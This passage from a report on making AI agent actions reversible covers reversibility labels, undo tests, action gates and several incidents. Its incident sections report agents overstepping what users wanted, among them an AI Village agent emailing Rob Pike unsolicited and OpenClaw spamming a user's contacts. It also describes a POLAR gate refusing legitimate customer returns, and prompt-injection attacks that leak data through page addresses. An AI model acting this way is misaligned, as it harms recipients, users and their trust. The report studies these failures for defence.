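| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information or causes permanent loss | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

About 21% of the tools are in R4, whereas Anthropic judged only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls irreversible. These figures are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, however rarely it is used, and agents read far more often than they publish or delete. The registry also initially classifies each tool by its broadest effect. Specific instructions can then lower the class, for example when the agent asks a file tool only for a preview.

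A user's own safeguards can also lower the class. If software saves a private file before the agent edits it, the edit can count as R1. If the save fails, the edit goes back to its original class. A backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Of these ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry's labels, and 67 of the other 73 were more pessimistic than the registry's. The sample included every tool in the two rarest classes, and weighting the results by class size gives a match of about 74%.

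Sufi's ratings matched 85% of the labels at the ends of the scale (R0 and R4) but only 21% of those in between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, only one kept that label. Some of the disagreement was about whether an automatic notification counts as an outsider seeing the change, and some was about who could carry out the recovery. This weakens the middle of the scale, where it would be most useful to an action gate, because a search is easy to tell from a public post without the scale.

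### How undoing a mistake can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery directly. Suppose an agent enters a wrong figure in a shared travel plan at 10:00, and a colleague adds a paragraph about insurance at 10:30. At 11:00 the user notices the wrong figure and restores the copy from 9:59, which corrects the figure but also removes the insurance paragraph.

The researchers compared three ways to undo an agent's change to a file. The simplest restores the whole saved copy. A more cautious one restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify what the agent changed, and removes only that.

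| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

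Each cell covers four small test files, which all gave the same result. The files differed only in characters and line endings, so the table shows how each procedure behaves but not how often it would succeed in an office.

The test shows a problem that the argument for selective watching omits. The longer a mistake stays in a shared file, the more people build on the file, and the harder it becomes to remove the mistake without removing their work. A user who restores an earlier copy of the whole file may not notice that this work is gone, because the figure they were worried about is now correct.

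The same thing happened with Git, the version-control system. Programmers save their changes in Git as "commits", and a standard command undoes the latest one. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, that command undid the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk.

In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and somebody later added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also erased that row. This returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, so a test comparing only those two states would have counted the recovery as perfect. In both cases, a simple check for later changes prevented the loss by blocking the automatic undo.

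Changing a value in an existing row was harder to undo. The database's rollback command did nothing because the agent's tool had already made the change permanent. Recovery worked when the software had saved the old value beforehand and wrote it back only if nobody had changed that row since.

An undo command can miss something even when no one has edited the files after the agent. When the agent made a commit in the middle of merging two versions of a project, Git's undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. The registry labels committing as restorable, so it needs an exception for commits made during a merge.

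An agent working in a browser can destroy a user's half-written message by closing a tab. Waghmare and Sufi tried reopening closed tabs in three browsers.

| Text in the closed tab | Chromium 158 and Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full text returns | Empty |
| Text box on a page that saves every change on the computer | Full text returns | Full text returns |
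| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty |

Chromium and Firefox also lost everything, including text the page had saved, when the researchers restarted them with a fresh profile. An agent that runs in its own temporary browser may lose data the same way. No single label for "close tab" fits all these cases, so software that relies on reopening tabs has to test the particular browser and website.

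### What a reversibility gate would have asked about

Waghmare and Sufi tested how the scale would work in a gate by replaying 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Most of the ordinary runs were simulated customer service. Another 949 runs contained prompt injections. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of the successful attacks to a particular action. They then counted how often each type of gate would have paused the agent.

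| Gate | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Asks about every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Uses the reversibility classes and tracks what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The gate caught 11 more attacks than the one that asks about every change, with nine more prompts, but all 11 depend on one rule. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because an attacker can have the agent put private data into the page's address. When the gate treated opening a page as ordinary reading, it caught 18 attacks, the same number as the gate that asks about every change. The distinction between restorable and compensable actions therefore contributed nothing to the gain.

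The scale also failed to reduce the number of prompts, which the researchers had hoped it would do. The gate would have asked about more than one call in five, while Anthropic's figures suggest a rate of eight in 1,000 for irreversible actions alone. Customer service consists largely of changing orders and bookings, and the default settings always refer those changes to a person. Saving copies of private files before the agent added to them would have removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs.

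If users refused as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers (13.6%), the 29 pauses would have stopped only about four attacks.

### Working out the undo before acting

A label indicates that recovery should be possible, but not how to do it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for the recovery steps before it lets the agent act. For each tool, a person first records which other tool reverses or compensates for it. When the agent proposes an action, the gate searches these entries for a sequence that would undo it, starting from the most recent step.

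Each recovery step receives a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores w, the author's confidence in the entry. A compensating action also loses points for whatever it fails to recover:

score = w · (1 − loss)

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. If the author is 90% confident that a flight can be cancelled and the loss is set at 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the agent may book. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.72 and the gate blocks the booking. One irreversible action therefore blocks the whole sequence. But small losses aren't added together, so ten bookings that each score 0.81 would pass even if the user couldn't afford ten cancellation fees.

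Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. For the shop, the score of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

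Blocked returns explain the shop results. With gpt-oss-120B, the gate blocked 150 attempts to process returns of delivered goods, because a return has effects outside the system. Customers ask for returns, so the gate should have asked for confirmation, but the tested version refused. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for confirmation, but they have no reliable results for it.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. One version of the gate recognised only exact reversals. The airline's list contained none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Weak models may do better when something stops them from acting. The gate also never carried out the recovery sequences it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

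### Rewinding the agent but not the world

Saving a copy just before a destructive step avoids the need to work out a recovery sequence. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that does this and keeps the model separate from the program that carries out its actions. A component called Chronicle saves the state beforehand so that the program can restore it if a check fails. The main result is that the design blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, which measures prevention and gives little evidence of how well Chronicle restores the saved state.

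Other systems save the agent's own memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that stores a complete new version of the agent's long-term memory whenever it changes, so a user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier version. The system does not try to undo what the agent did in other companies' services. It builds on Google's Agent Development Kit, which has a rewind function with the same limit.

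Rewinding an agent without reversing its actions can lead it to repeat them. If an agent pays an invoice and the user then rewinds it to a point before the payment to correct something else, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns of this problem. After a restore, the agent tends to write its request slightly differently, so the other service treats it as new. The remedy is to record irreversible actions somewhere the rewind does not affect. When the agent tries to repeat one, the software returns the recorded result instead of performing the action again.

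By June 2026, rollback was the rarest capability in the research Ding and colleagues surveyed. It appeared in 27 of 435 works, compared with 269 for retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only restore the agent's memory or reverse part of a longer task. Undoing effects in the outside world was "rarer still", though the survey gives no separate count. The survey may not cover ordinary undo tools unrelated to agents' memory. But the newer systems have not filled the gap, since ChronoMem does not undo outside effects and POLAR's gate never ran an undo.

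### A thank-you email nobody had asked for

Messages are the hardest common case to undo because their purpose is to reach an outsider. It is too late to delete a message once someone has read it, and apologizing for an unwanted message means sending the recipient a second one.

On December 25, 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received a long thank-you email from an AI agent and responded furiously. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from public logs. The sender was one of the agents in AI Village, a project by the nonprofit Sage that gives agents their own computers and email accounts. The agents' goal that week was to do random acts of kindness.

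The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's address in the public record of his code. By 18:37 UTC it had typed the address into Gmail. It then added the subject and six paragraphs of praise, and by 18:43 it had clicked "Send" and checked that the message had been sent.

For about six minutes, anyone following the agent could have seen whom it was writing to. *My pitch for the AI Village*, an appeal for funding, tells readers when to watch the agents live. There is no sign that anyone tried to stop this email, and a watcher would have had little reason to, because the agent had the right address and was doing what its organisers had asked.

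A confirmation prompt might not have helped either. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, wrote afterwards that the reaction was more negative than the team would have predicted. Someone who doesn't expect a message to annoy its recipient will probably approve it.

Checking the sent folder could have helped, though it could not have helped Pike. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own summary, describes agents sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators between December 22 and 26, before complaints led the agents to change course. No review could have recalled the first email, but a review on the first evening could have prevented most of the rest. Contrary to the argument for selective watching, discovering an irreversible mistake late is useful when the agent is about to repeat it.

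AI Village agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists in two weeks that autumn, although they had invented most of the addresses. Most of the emails contained factual errors. After Pike's complaint, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited email, but like Yue's request to wait, this was only an instruction to a model. Willison points out that closing the agents' email accounts would not have been enough, because an agent with a browser can open another.

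An agent can send many messages before its user notices. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage in early 2026. By his account in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. A limit of five messages an hour, enforced by the messaging software, would have given him time to notice while most were still unsent.

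### Drafts, delays and who looks at them

The simplest way to keep a message reversible is to give the agent draft-only access, so that the agent writes the message and a person sends it. Until the person sends it, they can delete the draft without any consequences.

In Gmail, the permission that lets a program create drafts also lets it send them, so restricting an agent to drafts requires a separate program that accesses the mailbox for it and offers only "create draft". A computer-use agent in a signed-in mailbox can click "Send" even if it has been told only to write drafts.

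With delayed sending, a message waits for a set time and then goes out unless somebody cancels it. Gmail's "Undo send" gives users up to 30 seconds to cancel. That is enough for a person who spots a typo just after clicking, but an agent's user may not be at the computer.

The two methods therefore differ most when nobody reviews the message. A draft stays unsent, so the harm is at worst a late reply, while a message in a delayed queue goes out with any mistakes it contains.

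The longer the delay, the more likely someone is to look in time. In the earlier example, mistakes in a message cost an average of $10 per task. Suppose the user checks the queue every two hours and catches 54% of the errors there, about the same rate as reviewers and live supervisors in the experiments.

| Delay before sending | Chance that the user looks in time | Saved per task |
|---|---|---|
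| 30 seconds | 0.4% | $0.02 |
| 10 minutes | 8% | $0.45 |
| 1 hour | 50% | $2.70 |
| 2 hours | 100% | $5.40 |

Holding a message for two hours saves as much as having someone watch the whole ten-minute task and stop every error they notice. The watcher's time cost $5, while reading one waiting message takes seconds. But two hours is too long for a reply about this afternoon's meeting. An alert on the user's phone would make a shorter delay useful. The alert would work much like a confirmation prompt, except that the message would be sent if the user ignored it.

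Software can check an agent's actions during the delay, even if no person does. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an "effect outbox". When the task is complete, the software checks the edits and messages together, then either applies the edits and sends the messages or discards both.

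Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records which results came from which sources, so it can trace the message back to the logs even if the wording has changed.

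In 45 workflows designed to involve such risks, Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built both the system and the comparison, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

Holding messages until the task ends also gives the agent time to find its own mistakes. If it writes a client an email with the wrong price and notices ten minutes later, it can correct the email in the outbox before the client sees it. But the agent can't hold a message when it needs the reply to continue, such as when it asks a colleague for a file.

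The check also has to include the right rule. Pike's email contained no secret and went to the correct address, so a search for leaks would have let it through. Holding every first message to a stranger until a person approved it would have stopped the email, provided the agent had no other way to send it. The person would then have seen the thank-you notes together in one queue, making it easier to ask whether anyone wants hundreds of them.
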